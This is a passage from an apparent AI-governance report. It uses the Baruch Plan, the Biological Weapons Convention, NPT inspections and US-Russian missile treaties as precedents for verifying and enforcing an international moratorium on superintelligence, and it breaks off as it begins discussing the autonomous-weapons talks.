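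The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior government science advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the influence of Groves's estimate partly to secrecy, which let him tell critics that they did not know the facts. Officials who expected a decades-long monopoly had less reason to bargain it away. By 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads.

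### Whether better terms would have worked

Many historians think US-Soviet rivalry ruled out any agreement. David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, long before Baruch spoke. On this account, the Soviet counterproposals were meant to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and they only had to look reasonable. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, each sufficient on its own. The two governments distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected very different things from a deal.

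Others put more of the blame on the American terms. The historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, suggests that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy" that Moscow would have to refuse. A milder view is that Baruch's team sincerely thought the plan was the most the United States could safely offer, but did not try hard to compromise because they expected the country to stay ahead for decades anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

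Both accounts can be true. Baruch may have offered terms that Stalin was bound to reject, and Stalin may have intended to reject any terms. The best evidence for the second point is the Soviet bomb programme, which continued throughout the talks. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the programme, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

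That recollection, from four decades later, cannot settle whether Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did or because he expected them to keep theirs. In the first case, the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, and gentler terms would have achieved nothing. In the second, they were in something closer to a trust dilemma, and a plan that let the Americans keep their bombs until the end could only confirm his fears. The speed with which Stalin began work on a bomb makes the first explanation more likely.

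### The plan as a model for AI

Both governments wanted the bomb at least as much as they wanted a limit on it. Stalin was building one, and Truman refused to give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not make its own, as Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts. The Authority was never created, so nobody knows whether it would have caught cheating in time. The Soviet test of 1949 surprised the United States, which shows how little it could learn from outside the Soviet Union at that time, but the plan would have put people inside the country. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not attack the Soviet programme. No treaty called on it to do so, but its restraint suggests that even an overwhelming military advantage might not have made Baruch's penalties certain.

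*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that writers on AI mostly treat the plan as a warning. Some, including Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), have nevertheless revived the idea of international control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cautions that an international monopoly on advanced AI research would meet some of the same obstacles as the atomic plans. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI would be harder to verify and is already a major commercial technology, largely in private hands. An authority could have taken over uranium in 1946 without disrupting much of the economy, whereas taking over the world's AI chips would affect companies and customers in many countries.

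The closest parallel is that one side is again ahead. No superintelligence exists yet, so a moratorium would not require anyone to destroy one, and in principle all countries could stop on the same day. But the United States would stop with better models than China, and China might see the halt as a way to keep it behind. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work the 2025 review discusses, argue that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The Americans would worry about losing their lead. In 1946 they expected to stay ahead during a transition lasting years. If Finke's estimate of a seven-month lead is right, China could catch up before inspectors had finished counting the chips, unless it had stopped too.

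There are also reasons to expect more cooperation than in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did then, and that their interests are less completely opposed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also points out that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

The main difference is that the atomic bomb had already destroyed two cities, whereas the danger from superintelligence is a forecast. That destruction helped win a hearing for proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including one for international ownership of mines and factories in every country. Supporters of a moratorium can't point to a comparable event. But Hiroshima also proved that the bomb worked, and Stalin began his crash programme the same month. A government deciding whether to build superintelligence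 has no such proof that it would bring victory.

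## The biological weapons ban and the Soviet programme that broke it

In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons, which use disease-causing organisms or their toxins, without asking for anything in return. Neither it nor the Soviet Union had been willing to give up its atomic programme first in 1946. In 1972 both countries joined others in signing a treaty to ban biological weapons. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it until the country dissolved.

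### A weapon of doubtful value

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would limit its biological research to defensive work such as immunisation. Over the next three years it destroyed its stocks of biological weapons, with American and foreign reporters watching, and began converting the facilities to other uses, including cancer research.

Nixon warned that biological weapons could have uncontrollable consequences, including global epidemics. His government also saw little military use for them. Disease acts slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would also have helped weaker countries more than a superpower. Joy later hoped that the same self-interest would lead countries to give up dangerous work in robotics.

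Some Soviet officials had similar doubts. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a faction in the defence ministry that considered the biological programme ineffective and, as Soviet nuclear forces grew, unnecessary, but that faction lost the argument. A government that expected superintelligence to outdo every existing weapon would find it much harder to give up.

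### What the convention forbids, and what it lacks

Negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together until Britain proposed a separate biological treaty. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a submission to the US Congress, the two superpowers then removed two provisions from the British draft, one banning research and the other allowing on-site verification.

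The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. An older agreement, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, prohibits their use. The convention lets countries keep dangerous organisms and toxins if they can justify the types and quantities for peaceful or protective purposes. The same bacteria in the same laboratory may therefore be legal or illegal, depending on what the government wants them for.

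A country that suspects a violation can consult the other parties to the treaty or complain to the Security Council, which can investigate. But the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, which did most to shape the treaty, could each veto an investigation of itself. In 2022 Russia complained to the Council about the United States and Ukraine, but its proposal for an investigation won only two of the fifteen votes.

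### A weapons programme under civilian cover

The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since 1928. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, about four months before the country signed the convention. A top-secret order that year created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be civilian but reported to a directorate of the armed forces' General Staff.

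The cover was plausible because the Soviet Union had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and dietary supplements. In 1974 a second order promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and manufacturing, so real civilian research grew alongside the weapons work.

The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. At least seven or eight plants stood in reserve for a major war. Leitenberg writes that these plants together could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of the order.

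Soviet officials classified the programme more highly than nuclear weapons because the convention was about to make it illegal. Even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how the leadership made its decisions. Western governments knew much less. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged Western intelligence from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value", according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of their 2012 book.

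### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. The city had a military biological facility that foreign intelligence services already knew about. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

The Soviet account of the death toll also changed. Early versions admitted few deaths or none, according to a 1988 CIA memo, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*. By 1988 the Soviet figure was 64 deaths in 79 cases. *Deadly anthrax poison released from Soviet bio-weapons plant* (2009) reports 66 deaths, from official records, and about 30 survivors.

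American intelligence analysts concluded in 1980 that the military had caused the outbreak, but some allies and independent experts thought the evidence was thin (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine its reports, which were mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, he doubted the sources because he saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax. In 1988 he still considered the Soviet explanation plausible.

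Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that military researchers had caused the outbreak. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* records that Meselson led investigations in the city that year and the next, which showed that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military facility. Dozens of people had died near a site already under suspicion, but the convention gave outsiders no right to inspect it, and they had argued about the cause for 13 years.

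### Protests after a defection

The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory, defected to Britain and told British and American officials about the programme. By then it had been violating the convention for 14 years.

Britain and the United States asked Moscow in March 1990 to shut the programme down. Their leaders and senior officials pressed the Soviet government to do so as many as fifteen more times by July 1991, according to Leitenberg. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes internal documents in which the leadership debated its cover-up during these protests. Neither Britain nor the United States made a formal complaint to the Security Council, where Moscow could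 have vetoed any action.

Under American pressure, Yeltsin acknowledged the offensive programme in 1992 and promised to end it. That September Russia agreed to let British and American visitors into its military biological sites. Talks on arranging the visits failed in 1996, and as of 2016 the military institutes remained secret. Foreign governments did gain access to former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, where they were paying to convert the laboratories to civilian work. Aid had achieved more than protest, but mainly because a new and much poorer government needed the money. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again claimed that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

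### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Soviet leaders may have believed that the United States was cheating too, and American agencies had encouraged them to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The CIA and the National Security Council did not find out until early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of the year.

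Leitenberg and Zilinskas, the two leading historians of the programme, wrote in their 2012 book that the deception may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax weapons (quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). But two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He also noted that Central Committee documents never mention it, although those documents date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

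The belief that the United States was cheating was certainly widespread below the leadership. Every former weapons scientist the two men interviewed had attended briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service, which claimed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services would have known that this was false. But military intelligence routinely exaggerated foreign threats to get money for weapons, and leading biologists had their own reason to go along with the claim. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and they knew that a military argument would persuade the leadership to pay for genetic research.

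Zilinskas lists other motives that did not depend on what the Americans did. The Soviet military wanted any new technology the West had, and it had a good chance of keeping the programme secret. Rivals would also find it harder to defend against weapons they didn't know about. That advantage was greatest if the United States really had disarmed, so planners who thought this way were in a prisoner's dilemma, and the ban made cheating more attractive to them.

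Officials who believed the KGB faced something closer to a trust dilemma, and inspections in the United States might have reassured them, though not easily. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons buildings in August 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial. Soviet intelligence never found an American site where offensive work might be continuing, but officials could explain this by claiming that the work had moved to universities and private companies, which no visit to a closed military base could disprove. The evidence as a whole suggests that the people who made the decision wanted the weapons more than they wanted the ban, and that fear of American cheating made the decision easier to justify.

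### The inspection protocol

The events of 1992 made the lack of inspections look like a serious mistake. Government experts had begun studying possible verification measures in 1991, and negotiations on a legally binding protocol followed. By 2001 negotiators had a detailed draft, under which countries would declare their most relevant facilities, receive visits from inspectors and accept investigations of suspected violations.

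The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations stopped. It objected mainly that inspections would not catch a determined cheat. Biological work is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge and equipment serve civilian and military purposes. A plant that grows microbes for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons, and inspectors have no rare material like uranium to track. A government could also hide its weapons work at an undeclared site. American officials feared that a clean inspection report would create false confidence.

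They also worried about what inspectors would learn from honest countries. Drug companies did not want to reveal their production methods, and the government did not want to expose weaknesses in its defences against biological attack. Coe and Vaynman identify this problem, in which the access needed to prove compliance reveals too much.

Supporters of the protocol argued that inspections could deter cheating even if they weren't certain to detect it, as in Gan's model of an AI pause. But nobody knew how likely inspectors were to find a hidden biological programme, or how other countries would have responded if they had found one.

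Countries are discussing verification again. A working group set up in 2022 met in Geneva in August 2026, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the talks, describes slow progress. Delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of their draft report, but Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. The group decides by consensus, so any one country can block the report.

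The group has one more session, in December 2026, before a conference of all the members in 2027. Even if it reaches a deal, inspections will not begin, because the draft would set up another group to discuss verification. The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned that the process could collapse without a deal.

In the meantime, countries can accuse one another without having to prove anything. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, claimed that the United States and its allies were violating the convention through more than 300 laboratories abroad. He offered no documentary evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). An inspectorate could check such claims, and might stop another government from using a false one as an excuse to cheat.

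### How far AI resembles biology

AI developers could raise most of the objections that drug companies raised in 2001. AI chips are dual-use too. Companies guard their model weights and training methods as valuable secrets, and armed forces would not want foreign inspectors to see what they use AI for. A treaty that prohibited AI research only when its purpose was to build superintelligence would leave inspectors to judge a government's intentions, as the biological convention does.

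The most important difference is the physical scale of the work. Dangerous biological work can fit into an ordinary laboratory, whereas training a leading AI model has so far taken a large, power-hungry data centre. A moratorium can also limit total training compute, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then have a numerical limit to check against, which the biological convention never included.

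Size does not make cheating obvious, though. The Soviet programme had dozens of facilities, and foreign intelligence services knew about the one in Sverdlovsk before the outbreak. They could not tell what was happening inside, and satellite images would not show what a data centre was being used for either. A forbidden training run is also unlikely to cause an accident as conspicuous as the one in Sverdlovsk. And if better software keeps reducing the computing power needed, AI will become more like biology, where the work can be done in small facilities.

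Pasechnik's defection gives some support to the whistleblower programmes that Scher and colleagues propose, but it also shows how long they might take to work. He was the first known defector from a programme with dozens of facilities, and he came forward 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

The United States could survive that delay. Leitenberg found that Soviet biological weapons could not reach any American state except Alaska, although they did threaten Europe and China. But if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, the effects of a violation that stayed hidden for even a few years could be irreversible.

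Defenders of the convention judge it by what most countries have done. It has 189 members, and CBW Events argues that it played a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons many people had feared. It even made the Soviet Union's weapons less useful, since the Soviet Union could not deter anyone with weapons it denied having. But many governments had little use for these weapons anyway, so it is hard to know how much of their restraint the treaty caused. A similar norm against superintelligence might discourage companies and smaller countries from building it, leaving fewer projects to watch. It would be much less useful against a great power that signed a moratorium and kept building.

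## Nuclear treaties since 1968: inspection, withdrawal and attack

Unlike the 1972 biological weapons ban, which had no inspectors, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, has relied on them from the start. Under later treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union also let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. These treaties helped to limit the spread and number of nuclear weapons, but they did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

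### The bargain of 1968

Serious negotiations on the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) began after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The treaty text, published by the UN's disarmament office, gives a special status to the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other members promised not to make or acquire them, and to accept inspections.

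In return, the members without bombs kept the right to civilian nuclear energy, and members with the technology agreed to share it. Every member also promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty set no date for it. The treaty has the usual exit clause, which requires three months' notice.

A country without nuclear weapons could gain from this bargain if its neighbours also went without them, and inspections gave it some evidence that they did. The five nuclear powers were promised few new rivals. Other governments worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered to have their own civilian plants inspected too. The treaty now has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

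Unlike the Baruch Plan, the NPT left dangerous plants under national control and relied on inspectors. The American consultants of 1946 had expected such an arrangement to fail.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections, which it calls safeguards. A non-nuclear member has to list the facilities where it holds nuclear material and report how much is in each. Inspectors then check a facility's records against the government's report and confirm that the uranium or plutonium is there. The agency's brochure *IAEA Safeguards* (2024) compares this to a bank audit. Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material.

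A government could try to evade this by taking a little material from many containers, so inspectors measure a random selection very precisely. If a government has tampered with 10 out of 100 containers, an inspector who tests 20 at random has about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the ten. The IAEA aims for that probability with the most sensitive materials, according to Baker.

Declarations are useful even when a government lies, especially if they list an amount for each site. One visit can then expose the lie, whereas an inspector has to know about every site to disprove a national total.

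Nuclear inspection takes fewer people than the consultants of 1946 expected. The IAEA has a core group of just over 275 inspectors for the whole world, about as many as the consultants thought a single uranium plant would need. In 2023 the inspectors carried out 3,136 checks in the field, and the regular safeguards budget was €162 million.

Timing is a weaker part of the system. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rule that detection should take about as long as a government would need to turn stolen material into bomb parts. In Gan's notation, the detection time (D) then roughly equals the time the violator needs (T), so any delay in responding (L) lets the violator finish first. However, the rule assumes that the government has already made and tested the rest of the bomb, so a less prepared violator would need longer.

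### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq belonged to the NPT and admitted inspectors to its declared facilities, but it also worked secretly on a bomb, mostly at undeclared sites, and the IAEA did not notice. The programme came to light in 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. The Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, and inspectors with exceptional powers searched the country. Baker judges that Iraq had nearly succeeded in making nuclear weapons.

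The inspectors had missed it because the original safeguards agreements were designed to check declared material and gave inspectors very little power to look for anything else. According to Baker, the usual explanation is that negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and thought most countries could not build a complete set. Libya and Syria later built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement.

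In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors follow the whole process from uranium mines to nuclear waste. They can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice, and visit research centres and factories that make sensitive equipment even if no nuclear material is present. They can also take dust samples elsewhere in the country to look for traces of work with uranium or plutonium, which leaves particles that are hard to remove completely.

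Inspectors still need to know where to look, and Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable. An inspection can turn a tip into evidence that other governments will believe, which a spy agency may be unable to do alone because it serves its own country's interests.

Signing the protocol is voluntary, and 144 states were applying it by June 2025, according to the IAEA. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 non-nuclear states with both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still checking whether they had any undeclared material. Baker knows of no country except Iran that pursued a bomb while applying the protocol. That is encouraging, but a government planning a secret programme would have good reason not to sign.

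Punishment eventually ended Iraq's nuclear programme, but the coalition had gone to war over Kuwait, not over the NPT. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might have finished a bomb before anyone knew enough to stop it.

### North Korea's withdrawal

The original safeguards worked as intended in North Korea, where the first inspections, in 1992, showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. It froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, but the deal collapsed at the end of 2002 and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

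North Korea announced its withdrawal again on 10 January 2003. It claimed that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, so it did not need to wait another three months. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 12 February, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). The Council imposed no sanctions in 2003, 2004 or 2005. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and heavy sanctions since then have not made it give up its weapons.

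Other governments had more than ten years' warning of a possible violation, and almost four years between the withdrawal and the test, but they had no punishment they were willing to use. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, so an attack was extremely risky, and China could veto sanctions against its ally. The notice period that Finke proposes for an AI agreement would likewise help only if the other members were willing to act.

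### Iran and the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, and enrichment raises that proportion. Under its 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed not to enrich beyond 3.67 percent, well below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which inspectors used to find unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its nuclear work, stopped applying the protocol in 2021 and later enriched uranium to 60 percent.

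The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) has published what it presents as the text of an IAEA report, which includes a chronology of the 2025 crisis over Iran's nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its staff for their safety.

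Iran had told the agency on 12 June about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the following day, but the bombing started first. In *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, Weiss (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that had not been attacked, according to a board statement by the head of the IAEA (2025). The board then voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran promptly account for its enriched uranium. Russia and China voted against, Radio Farda (2025) reported. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

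A second war began on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, its first referral of the country in 20 years. Between the start of the war and mid-November, inspectors were able to visit only the Bushehr power plant. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency's finding that it could not rule out the diversion of declared material. Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that losing track of this material does not prove that Iran has diverted it.

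Each side blames the other for the loss of access. The United States, Britain, France and Germany argue that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran, Russia and China reply that full inspections can resume only after the attacks and threats end, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

The attacks damaged Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA saw no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). But the attacks also ended the inspections that had measured Iran's stockpile precisely. An attack on data centres to enforce a moratorium could also end inspections, leaving outsiders unsure how many chips had survived and where they were.

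The 2015 deal with Iran also included a punishment that no veto could block, which Baruch had wanted in 1946. Old UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board treated the old sanctions resolutions as back in force, but Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid, and the deal could not make them apply the sanctions.

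Iran stopped short of building a bomb and suffered two rounds of attacks, while North Korea built one and has not been attacked. Another government might conclude that finishing a weapon quickly and in secret is safer than staying just below the limit.

### How enemies counted each other's missiles

The NPT did not limit the American and Soviet arsenals. The superpowers negotiated their own limits, starting with the SALT I agreements of 1972. The Soviet Union refused inspections because it feared espionage, so each side relied on national technical means, chiefly satellites that photographed missile silos and radar that tracked test flights.

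The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles, with their locations and dimensions. Inspectors visited the declared sites to count and measure the missiles, while satellites and other intelligence helped reveal any missing from the list.

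Each country also stationed up to 30 monitors outside one of the other's missile factories. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and could X-ray the cargo if necessary, but they could not enter the factory. A complete ban made violations easier to detect, since any test flight at a forbidden range was evidence of one. By mid-1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

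In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the accusation rested on American intelligence. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations. The United States withdrew in August 2019, citing the Russian missile, and American officials also complained that the treaty had never bound China. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, but detection did not bring Russia back into compliance. The main penalty was that the United States became free to build the same kind of missile.

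### New START and its expiry

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile after the host had put covers over them. This partly solved the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, because inspectors could verify the number without learning how the weapons were designed.

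Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, saying it could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies were supporting Ukraine. It also stopped sending data. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

In WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations, argues that the treaty's limits restrained a Russian build-up and that American intelligence could tell whether Russia was breaking them. According to the same report, the United States never accused Russia of exceeding the limits. Both countries seem to have kept to them for several years with almost no inspections, although neither had much to gain from a few more warheads.

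The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. He said he wanted a better agreement that included China. China refused to join talks while its arsenal was so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), the American official Thomas DiNanno argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate.

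Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman said it was hard to imagine any informal extension, but both governments agreed that talks should start soon (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that there was still no dialogue. At the end of September, the same spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

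### Two readings of the record

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued a bomb while they were non-nuclear members of the NPT, and none acquired one while still a member. He also found no attempt to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under full safeguards.

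Optimists add that inspections started small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the first IAEA rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise accepted inspections of their medium-range missiles before inspections of their more important long-range ones. Governments came to accept visits they would once have called an intolerable breach of sovereignty.

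It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaties caused. The United States had promised to protect many of the countries that could have built a bomb, and others had no use for one. But without inspections, a government that preferred to stay non-nuclear would have had less reason to believe its neighbours were doing the same.

Sceptics reply that the treaties never required the strongest countries to give up their most powerful weapon. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses the IAEA as a model for AI, notes that the five permanent members of the Security Council have nuclear weapons while denying them to others. More than 50 years after promising to work towards disarmament, the United States and Russia still have about 4,000 warheads each. Even the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, left both countries with other missiles that could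 reach the same targets.

### A treaty that binds the leaders first

For most countries, a moratorium on superintelligence would resemble the NPT. They would agree not to build superintelligence, accept inspectors and keep the civilian uses of AI. The United States and China would both have an interest in stopping anyone else from overtaking them. Scher and colleagues borrow from this model and point out that the NPT also left the details of inspection to separate agreements with each country. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares their proposed inspectorate to the IAEA.

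A moratorium would have to bind the United States and China equally, so the missile treaties between the United States and Russia are closer precedents. Those treaties left much more room for error than a moratorium would. If Russia had hidden 50 warheads above the New START limit, it would have had about 3 percent more than the treaty allowed, and the United States could still have retaliated against a nuclear attack. A single hidden project could defeat a moratorium if superintelligence gave a decisive military advantage. Inspectors would need to be more reliable than those who checked missiles, or the limit would have to be low enough that a modest violation was not yet dangerous.

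Nobody has a superintelligence to give up, so the United States and China would be promising not to build one, much as non-nuclear countries promised in 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons. That is easier than disarming. Scher, like Katzke and Futerman, also stresses that superintelligence would endanger whoever builds it, and a government that believed this would prefer the limit to the weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers critics who object that countries do not yet agree about the danger.

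Baker is cautiously optimistic about detecting violations of rules for training AI on thousands of specialised chips. He thinks the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame, if researchers first developed affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and governments started with a limited system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less hopeful, because nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements and nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. Both can be right, since inspectors might count chips successfully and still not know how dangerous a model was.

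A limit on training compute would also be less stable than a limit on plutonium. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for one bomb, and better software cannot reduce that amount. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute required for training falls by a factor of three each year. If the plutonium requirement fell at that rate, 8 kilograms would become about 33 grams after five years.

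The nuclear record is least reassuring on punishment. Iraq lost its programme after losing a war, and Iran was bombed, but neither had nuclear weapons. Russia does, and its main penalty for the missile banned by the INF Treaty was the end of the treaty. If the United States or China violated a moratorium, the main penalty would probably be that the other country resumed its own development. The United States could wait five years between accusing Russia and leaving the INF Treaty because it had other weapons to deter an attack. If a rival were close to superintelligence, the United States might be able to wait only months.

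## The talks on banning autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

In November 2026 the members of a United Nations weapons convention agreed to spend two more years working on rules for lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The talks are the most direct test so far of whether military powers will accept limits on AI. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has called for binding rules since 2013, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014.

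### A convention that works by consensus

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It has a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. It would bind only the countries that accepted it.

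The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They have not restricted a new kind of weapon in 30 years. Countries that wanted to ban cluster munitions eventually left the convention's meetings and made their own treaty in 2008.

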